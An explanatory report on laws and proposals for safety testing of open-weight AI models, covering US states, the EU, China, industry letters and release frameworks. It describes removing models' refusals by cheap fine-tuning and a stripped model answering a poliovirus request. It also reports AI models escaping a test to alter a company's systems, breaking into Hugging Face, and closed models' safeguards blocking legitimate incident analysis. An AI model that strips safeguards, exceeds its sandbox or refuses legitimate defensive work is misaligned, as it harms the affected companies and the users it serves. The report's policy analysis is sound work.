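New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's approach and does not exempt open-weight models. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. State lawmakers originally passed a stricter version in 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped the publication of a dangerous open-weight model. Lawmakers dropped the ban in a later agreement with the governor.

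Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outside auditors could catch a company that reports tests it never ran. But a developer might publish the weights of several models between audits, and the auditor's findings would come too late to keep them private.

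These laws may have little effect on the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. California's definitions don't exclude foreign developers, and a group as large as Alibaba exceeds the revenue threshold, but a smaller company might not. Few developers disclose how much computing power they used. The state would also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business in the United States.

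### The EU's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes companies that offer the weights for free as part of their business. All these developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model.

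Article 53 exempts open-source models from the last two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

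Many open-weight models may therefore not be open-source under the EU's definition. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires separate agreements for some businesses. The chairmen of the House committees describe the same trend in other Chinese models' licences.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model still doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing it.

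The EU limit is a tenth of California's, and this affects which open-weight models each law covers. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces it trains on. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion pieces. Its total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵. The EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, while California's law would not cover it at all. With the same amount of text, a model would have to use more than 550 billion parameters at a time to pass California's limit. Most of the largest open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text, so even one with trillions of them could be below it.

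A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 states these duties in general terms. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

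Under the Code, signatories should make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This is a fairly direct argument for worst-case testing of open-weight models. Signatories should also secure the weights against theft until they publish them.

The Code also expects qualified independent evaluators to test a model, in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through a suitable assessment. The second is for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint any. Few groups can repeat a study like OpenAI's, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

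Signatories write a report on each model's risks before release and normally give it to the EU's AI Office by the release date. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim one on time. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so it might receive it on the day the weights become public.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

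An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect the copies people already have, so the threat of a fine has to influence developers mainly before they release the model.

The Act also does little about people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, at a cost of $4,400, would take far less computing power than that.

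### China regulates services more than weights

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires a security assessment and a filing with regulators for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include popular chatbots. The measures exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

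Z.ai therefore needs to complete these steps for a public chatbot in China. The measures don't separately require developers to test or file a model before posting its weights on a site such as Hugging Face. A Chinese company that downloads the weights and builds its own public service must meet the requirements for that service.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out what the assessment should involve. It is far more specific than anything in the American laws. A company should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and another of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is tested on from the second bank. To check for excessive caution, the standard also includes a set of harmless questions, of which the model should refuse no more than 5%.

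The standard mostly concerns content, including political speech, discrimination, privacy and false information. A model could pass and still be very good at writing exploits. The refusal score is also a poor guide to how a downloaded copy will behave after fine-tuning.

Version 2.0 of the same standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, does discuss open-source models. It warns that flaws in a published model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can use such models to train harmful ones. The framework recommends precautions but isn't binding.

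China may tighten its rules as its models improve. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying that Beijing may come to see such models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Beijing has strong reasons not to restrict the release of model weights. The chairmen note that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Chinese companies have won many of their foreign users by publishing weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, four months after Witzke's warning. A Chinese restriction on releasing weights would affect the supply of powerful open-weight models more than any American or European rule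 now in force.

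## Should open-weight developers have to submit to safety testing?

Developers of the most capable open-weight models should probably have to submit to safety testing. Publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it less dangerous, and the developer can no longer fix problems that testers find later. Most arguments against regulating open-weight models are arguments against banning them, and do not rule out compulsory testing. It is much harder to say when a government should block a release, because that depends on very uncertain estimates of how many deaths the model might cause and on whether other countries would block it too.

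### Four positions

The public debate tends to run together four different policies.

| Position | Before release | If a test shows serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| No special duty | The developer chooses what to test | The developer decides what to do |
| Duty to test and publish | The developer tests the model and publishes a summary | The developer decides, but the public can see the result |
| Mandatory outside testing | An independent body tests the model | The developer can still release it |
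| Power to block | An independent body usually tests the model | The government can stop the release |

People who oppose a special testing duty for open-weight developers may object to AI regulation in general or only to rules that single out open models. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, opposes most AI regulation. He said that a regulatory regime would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours of completing any official process, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia takes a narrower view. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the company said the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" and need managing wherever companies deploy advanced AI. Someone who agrees with Nvidia could still support a testing law that also covered closed models.

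Anthropic used to support only a duty to test and publish. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so stricter rules might have missed the real dangers. The company therefore backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, has commented on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute points out that the rule would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A missed deadline would matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed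 model could still act on the results if CAISI finished testing after release.

By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also wants a ban on models that fail their review.

Some members of Congress agree. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require developers of advanced models to get approval before every release. AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders want a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for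 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### Why publishing the weights shouldn't excuse a developer

In August 2026, after news that the US federal review would leave out open-weight models, MacCarthy argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of a model's ordinary use to an acceptable level. In MacCarthy's view, publishing the weights is a separate business decision that shouldn't affect this duty.

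His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, a testing contractor's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to require a review of version 1.1 but exempt version 1.2 because its weights are open, since open weights let more people use a model in more ways.

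This argument shows that open-weight developers should face at least the same tests as closed ones, but not that they should face tougher tests, and MacCarthy doesn't claim otherwise.

In a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Amodei wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers have so little control over them after release. But he thinks all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed", should be tested to determine whether each one is too dangerous. He opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese models because those likely to misuse the models are mostly not legitimate American companies.

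Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if its open-weight rivals had to slow down. Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company has never released an open-weight model, and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic's commercial interest is a fair reason to read its proposals closely, but it doesn't make the argument about withdrawal wrong.

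The strongest reason for testing open-weight models before release is that nobody can undo the release. Suppose testers take a month to find a serious flaw and the developer takes another week to fix it. If the developer releases a closed model before testing it, the public is exposed to the flaw for about five weeks. With an open-weight model, the exposure has no clear end and could last for years.

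Testing helps only if it finds the flaw and somebody acts on the result. The benefit is smaller if an equally dangerous model is already available to download, which is the marginal-risk argument again.

### What the industry letter defends

The best-known case for open weights is Nvidia's three-page letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It came out on July 24, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

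The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed by August 3, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

The signatories make three main arguments. The first is that open weights lower prices by increasing competition, both between model developers and between the companies that host models or build products on them. The second is that open weights give customers more control and keep them from depending on one supplier. The third is that open weights help security, because defenders get capable models and many outside researchers can look for problems.

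There is good evidence for the research benefit, since most ways researchers use models require access to the weights. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same point to members of the House on December 1. Nvidia sells many of the chips that people use to run downloaded models, so it has as much of a stake in this debate as Anthropic does.

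The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments shouldn't prohibit open weights or impose "premature restrictions". But they don't mention compulsory testing, and they want public investment in evaluation frameworks and praise openness for allowing "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". A company could sign the letter and also support a testing law without contradicting itself. People who cite the letter as evidence that the industry rejects mandatory testing are reading too much into it.

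Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes fix it within days. Defenders may be much worse off in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. So the balance probably differs between fields, and we could infer little about biology from a good record in cybersecurity.

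### How GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face

The best example of the defensive benefit is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models caused during a safety test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but didn't yet know whose models were responsible. Its security team sent the log to leading closed models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

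The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. AI did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded that American companies had no reason to restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes him as saying that the leading closed labs want the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Hugging Face was more careful, writing that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident.

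This is only one incident, but it shows that a defender may need a model that no provider can restrict. Closed developers could approve known security teams in advance, which would help with the blocked requests but wouldn't keep the data in-house.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, and Hugging Face needed the model about four weeks later. If a compulsory review had taken a month, the team would probably have had to use an older model. The episode shows that delay has a downside, but it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea, since Z.ai could still have released GLM-5.2 after a review.

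### What the "Open-Weight Paradox" adds

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different case against restriction in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that cutting off access to open-weight models can move the risk somewhere less visible. Without a supervised alternative, some people will use models in secret, some will turn to suppliers outside Western rules, and poorer countries will depend more heavily on foreign cloud companies.

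The evidence that people would get around limits on model weights is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around limits on chips and office software, but not how many would get around a limit on model weights, or whether those people would be the dangerous ones. A ban could still stop a few would-be attackers even if ten thousand hobbyists ignored it.

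The argument about poorer countries is stronger. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where companies rent out computing, in only 39 countries. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with AI chips, and all other countries together had 52. Most governments can't train a leading model, so their main way to get a model they control is to download one. If Washington or Beijing blocked a release, those countries would lose a lot and have no say in the decision.

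Gomes includes evaluations before release as one layer of protection but places most hope in hardware. Future AI chips could record large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority, and chips that failed to check in would lose some of their abilities. Gomes admits that existing chips would keep running for years without these controls, and that governments could use the controls for surveillance or to hurt commercial rivals. The paper is best read as an argument against relying on restriction alone.

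### Is testing pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards?

Critics of mandatory testing often object that a regulator could approve a model that refuses dangerous requests, and a week later someone could publish a copy that refuses nothing. MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who used a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed. Yoon told the model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered.

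MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, through the company's own service and for less than $0.20, broke the model's safety training.

This reply is true but rather weak. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. Also, a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, ban the customer or close the service, none of which the developer of an open-weight model can do.

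A better reply is that the objection applies to only some of the tests. Imagine two models that each refuse 98% of dangerous requests. After someone removes the refusals, one model gives advice that a biology student could see is bad, and the other outperforms experts at planning experiments. A safeguard evaluation gives both models the same score, but a capability evaluation of the modified copies shows the difference because the testers assumed that the safeguards would fail.

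Yoon's demonstration has the same limit. It shows that the refusals were gone, but not whether the instructions would have worked. Capability evaluations are meant to check that, and they require people with the right expertise.

The objection is therefore sound against a law that relies mostly on refusal rates, but it has little force against one that requires worst-case testing. Safeguard evaluations are still useful to people who run the model as released, but they shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether the weights are safe to publish.

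### Can a national rule work when weights cross borders?

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights.

MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He adds that driving a model underground would deter ordinary users, even if a determined criminal could still find it. He compares this with gun control, which reduces harm although some criminals keep their guns.

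Guns are not a very good comparison, because nobody can copy a gun in seconds. Gomes prefers the example of strong encryption. The US government tried to restrict its export in the 1990s and failed because people could copy the code. MacCarthy also mentions child sexual abuse material, which is probably the closest comparison. Anyone can copy the files, but the law still makes them much harder to find and host.

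A ban on hosting would be most effective against the largest models, because few people can run them on their own machines. It would do little to stop someone from running a small model on a laptop, and an attacker with money could use a cloud company in another country.

This objection applies less to a testing duty than to a ban, because testers can learn about a model even if its developer ignores the duty. CAISI already tests Chinese models without needing their developers' permission. A national duty would also bind domestic developers, whose models matter too, but it couldn't make a foreign company test a model before publishing it.

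For that reason Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would hurt China too. MacCarthy would require both open and closed models to comply with American safety rules to be sold in the United States, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with Beijing.

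Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that an American proposal to require testing of open-weight models would look more sincere if the United States had leading open-weight models that the rules would also bind. Otherwise, China might see the proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. If American developers stopped releasing open-weight models, people worldwide would also have fewer alternatives to Chinese models, which CAISI found have weaker safeguards than closed American models.

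Some cooperation has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomes a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents. This is a much smaller step than a shared rule on testing. Until countries agree on such a rule, a national rule can reduce the number of dangerous models that a country's developers release, but it can't control how many its people can download.

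### Do testing costs favour large companies?

A serious evaluation costs roughly the same whether the developer is rich or poor. If it costs $5 million, that is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half for one that earns $10 million. Forkast, a trade publication, describes Amodei's plan as "high-barrier compliance that favors established incumbents".

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic (2026)) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Universities and most start-ups would have no new duties.

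These limits deal with most of the objection, but they could exempt dangerous open-weight models, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. A well-funded start-up could train a leading open-weight model, stay under both financial limits and not have to test it. Anthropic expects that the computing threshold may need to be replaced by one based on capability, since training a dangerous model will probably get cheaper. For open-weight models, though, the financial limits look weaker than the computing threshold.

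A more flexible approach would match the testing effort to the danger. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that the evaluations EU law requires must already be suitable (they help achieve the law's aim), necessary (no lighter measure would work as well) and balanced (the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit). They warn that regulators still lack a method for deciding when an evaluation meets these conditions.

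The idea could be applied by starting with cheap tests. A small developer could remove its model's refusals and run a public biology benchmark. If the model did badly, as most small models would, testing would end there, after a few days. Only a model that did well would go on to the more expensive tests, which would involve hidden questions, expert reviewers and further training on dangerous material.

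Governments could also fund evaluators or reward developers. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with public money or from a shared industry fund, so that they don't depend on the company they are judging. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, which would give developers a reason to welcome testing.

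But exemptions and subsidies don't solve the problem of delay. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October, so a one-month review would take up about a third of the time that such a model is the company's best. A rule that treated everyone alike would delay closed developers just as long, but they can earn money from a model they already host while testers examine the next one. A small company with a single model can't, so a firm deadline for the testers matters more to it than the fee does.

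### When would blocking a release be worth it?

An unnecessary testing requirement would do fairly little harm, but unnecessarily blocking a model's release would do more. Supporters of blocking therefore need to show that some releases would do more harm than good.

Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, is unusual in quantifying the risk. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-protected closed models had that ability.

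"In expectation" means averaged over everything that might happen. In most years nobody would die, and in a very few years millions would. The simplest version of the calculation is

expected deaths per year = extra chance of a pandemic per year × deaths in that pandemic

Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and the extra chance of a similar pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At exactly 0.1%, that gives 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to be more than three times as deadly as COVID-19. Greenblatt expects very deadly pandemics to account for much of the total, so the 100,000 figure can be consistent with these estimates, but a small change in a guessed probability changes it by tens of thousands of deaths.

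The estimate also depends on how many moderately competent people want to carry out such an attack, which nobody knows. One widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings.

Better defences would reduce the estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders and customers more carefully, which Greenblatt thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. If filtering halved the expected deaths and screening then removed a little over half of the rest, fewer than 25,000 a year would remain. That is still a terrible number, but the case for blocking a model depends partly on what governments do about biology laboratories.

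Even so, Greenblatt doesn't support a block. He worries much more about AI systems escaping human control, and thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. He puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. If publishing the weights lowered that risk by one part in 16,000, it would offset a year of the deaths from biological weapons.

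Readers who don't share that starting point will get a very different answer. Someone who thinks the larger risk is a thousand times smaller would need open weights to reduce it by about 6%, which is a lot for a single policy. Greenblatt also admits that open weights could increase the larger risk by helping more people improve AI in general. He therefore refuses to campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but thinks people who share his worries shouldn't campaign against them either. He is much firmer on testing than on blocking releases, and says it would be "unacceptable" for companies not to evaluate their models properly for this danger.

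But he thinks open weights will probably do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that can speed up research on new biological weapons, but expects releasing their weights to be harmful on balance too.

Today's open-weight models may be some way from the first of these levels. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that they aren't capable enough to begin improving themselves, and that smaller companies lack the computing power to use them that way. Its writer works for a company that serves open-weight models. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to current models, and open-weight models have been matching the abilities of closed ones within months.

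To be useful, a power to block open-weight models would also have to apply before release. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in a model "as deployed". The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. These measures work for closed models, but with an open-weight model the agency would be acting after the weights had spread.

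That makes it a form of licensing, which gives officials more room for abuse. Anthropic proposes limits such as making the agency go to court, barring it from relying on its own view of the risk, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. American courts might also object. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

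### What the US government concluded in 2024

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) produced the most careful official American study of whether the government should restrict powerful models with widely available weights, but it is now more than two years old. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) concluded that the evidence on marginal risk wasn't sufficient to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future.

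NTIA and Greenblatt handle uncertainty differently. Greenblatt makes a rough estimate of the deaths and asks what would outweigh them. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government imposed a heavy burden, partly because a ban would prevent researchers from gathering that evidence. NTIA's approach is sensible when mistakes are reversible, but less so when the first clear evidence of danger might be an attack using a model that nobody can withdraw.

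NTIA's conclusion, which people still cite as an argument against restrictions, was a judgement about the models of 2024. One of NTIA's examples of rapid progress was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Two years later, Kimi K3 finished UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. NTIA might reach the same conclusion today, but the evidence would be quite different.

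NTIA also recommended that the government define which models should be tested *before* their developers publish the weights, and make the results public as far as possible. Supporters of openness mention this recommendation less often. NTIA also proposed tracking the lag between closed and open-weight models, which it called the "policymaking runway". Officials would use that time to set a threshold for each risk and choose possible responses in advance. CAISI and UK AISI now measure this lag regularly, but their test of Kimi K3 included no such threshold.

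## What release norms have developers and researchers proposed?

Most proposals would add a range of options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers. They disagree mainly about who should choose. The most detailed proposal, which Z.ai helped write, leaves the choice to the developer, while others give a larger role to government institutes or an independent body. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 suggests a weakness in relying on developers, because the company had not finished testing the model when it announced its timeline for publishing the weights.

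### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published a voluntary framework for releasing open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best closed models. They adapted it from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the general framework's rules depend on the developer keeping control of the model after release.

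A developer that follows the new framework considers four "dimensions" of a release.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | How publishing the weights changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and the developer can't watch |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | More people can misuse or modify it, and accidents are harder to foresee |
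| Enabling capability | Which harmful tasks the model makes possible | The developer has to include skills that an attacker could bring out by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can run the model on their own systems too |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would let society absorb more biological risk.

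Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine and free fine-tuning tools, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The developer of a closed model can try to block some of these people, but an open-weight release is available to all of them at once, and the stronger groups can help the weaker ones by publishing copies of the model with its refusals removed.

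This is why the framework sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack. A closed service that blocks 990 requests would help ten people, but all 1,000 could get help if someone has published a copy of an open-weight model without refusals. To keep the danger the same, a developer therefore has to set a lower capability limit for models it publishes than for models it keeps closed. Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower, and they suggest the thresholds could rise if users of open models become good at spotting threats.

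The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is acceptable even from modified copies. The developer publishes the weights and documentation, and uses whatever feedback it can get to follow the model's effects.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra precautions. The developer might keep the model on its own servers while it continues testing, or give the weights only to approved researchers.
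- **Red:** The model has crossed a "red line" for a particular danger, such as biological threats. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If the weights are already public, society has to rely on other defences.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models.

| Ability compared with the best closed models | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
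| Higher | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About the same | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simpler tests and self-governance by the industry and its users |

This scale saves effort on models that add little marginal risk, but its serious weakness is that it relaxes testing for models that are still dangerous. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would have needed an outside audit or at least standard tests in spring 2026. Once closed models have moved far enough ahead, an equally capable model will need only simple tests, even though it could break into a badly protected company just as easily. Defenders will have had time to prepare, but some won't have used it. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to check periodically whether many small increases in risk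 have added up to a large one.

The framework also leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Greenblatt is less confident that this will stay true as models improve.

### What the framework leaves to the developer

Tse and colleagues recommend that the developer make a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions. The framework has no formula for combining them and no score that puts a model in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model. Nobody outside the company can overrule the developer's judgment.

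Z.ai's involvement has advantages. Its staff know what a developer can realistically do before a release, and other Chinese companies may take the advice more seriously because a competitor helped write it. But Z.ai also helped write a standard that people will use to judge its own models, and the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

The framework is more than a defence of what Z.ai already does, though. Tse and colleagues think it is necessary to test what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. RAND's review suggests that most developers fall well short of that.

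Concordia AI has also begun to provide the kind of outside evaluation that the framework recommends. It designed and ran the safety tests for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid a fee that the two had agreed on in advance, so it didn't depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are stronger terms than METR had for its gpt-oss review, when OpenAI could approve METR's account of the review. But the assessment came out in late November, too late to affect the decision to release the model, since Z.ai had already included this version of V4 Pro in its published comparisons by the end of August.

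### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and gave selected security partners access to it in controlled environments. It held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

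The delay applied only to the model's weights. DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai's coding subscriptions, which start at $18 a month, already supported GLM-5.3 in mid-August. This was a reasonable way to stage the release, since Z.ai could still monitor subscribers and cut them off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding those of the main model. It gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is hard to tell whether this release undermined the delay.

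Z.ai said it had added three protections to GLM-5.3: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy.

Z.ai announced on August 28 that the weights were available, according to IT之家's report on *GLM-5.3*. Anyone could download them from Hugging Face without applying for access. By September 2, people had downloaded the main model about 94,000 times and Flash about 441,000 times, as the Italian technology company noze reports in *GLM-5.3*.

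Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model's scores on three hacking benchmarks and describes the software, time limits and internet restrictions used in the tests, which helps outsiders repeat them. But Z.ai had already published the scores with the August 14 announcement, so they can't be the results of the two weeks of safety testing that followed.

The model card includes no results from that safety testing. It doesn't report what the security partners found, how often the model refused harmful requests, or what it could do after someone removed its refusals. It also doesn't state what result would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. Z.ai could have disclosed much of this safely, since reporting standards such as STREAM let developers redact dangerous details.

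Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was at the frontier in finding bugs but well behind in exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). But it completed 105 tasks on ExploitGym, compared with 181 for Fable 5 and 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework that Z.ai later helped write doesn't specify which of these abilities should determine how much testing the model needs.

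### Could two weeks of testing have changed the decision?

Two weeks is long enough to run many capability tests. The version of ExploitGym that Z.ai used has 869 tasks, each with a limit of up to six hours. Running them one at a time could take about 5,200 hours, but a tester who ran 100 at a time could finish in a little over two days. If Z.ai had discovered a far more dangerous skill than it expected, it would have had time to postpone the release.

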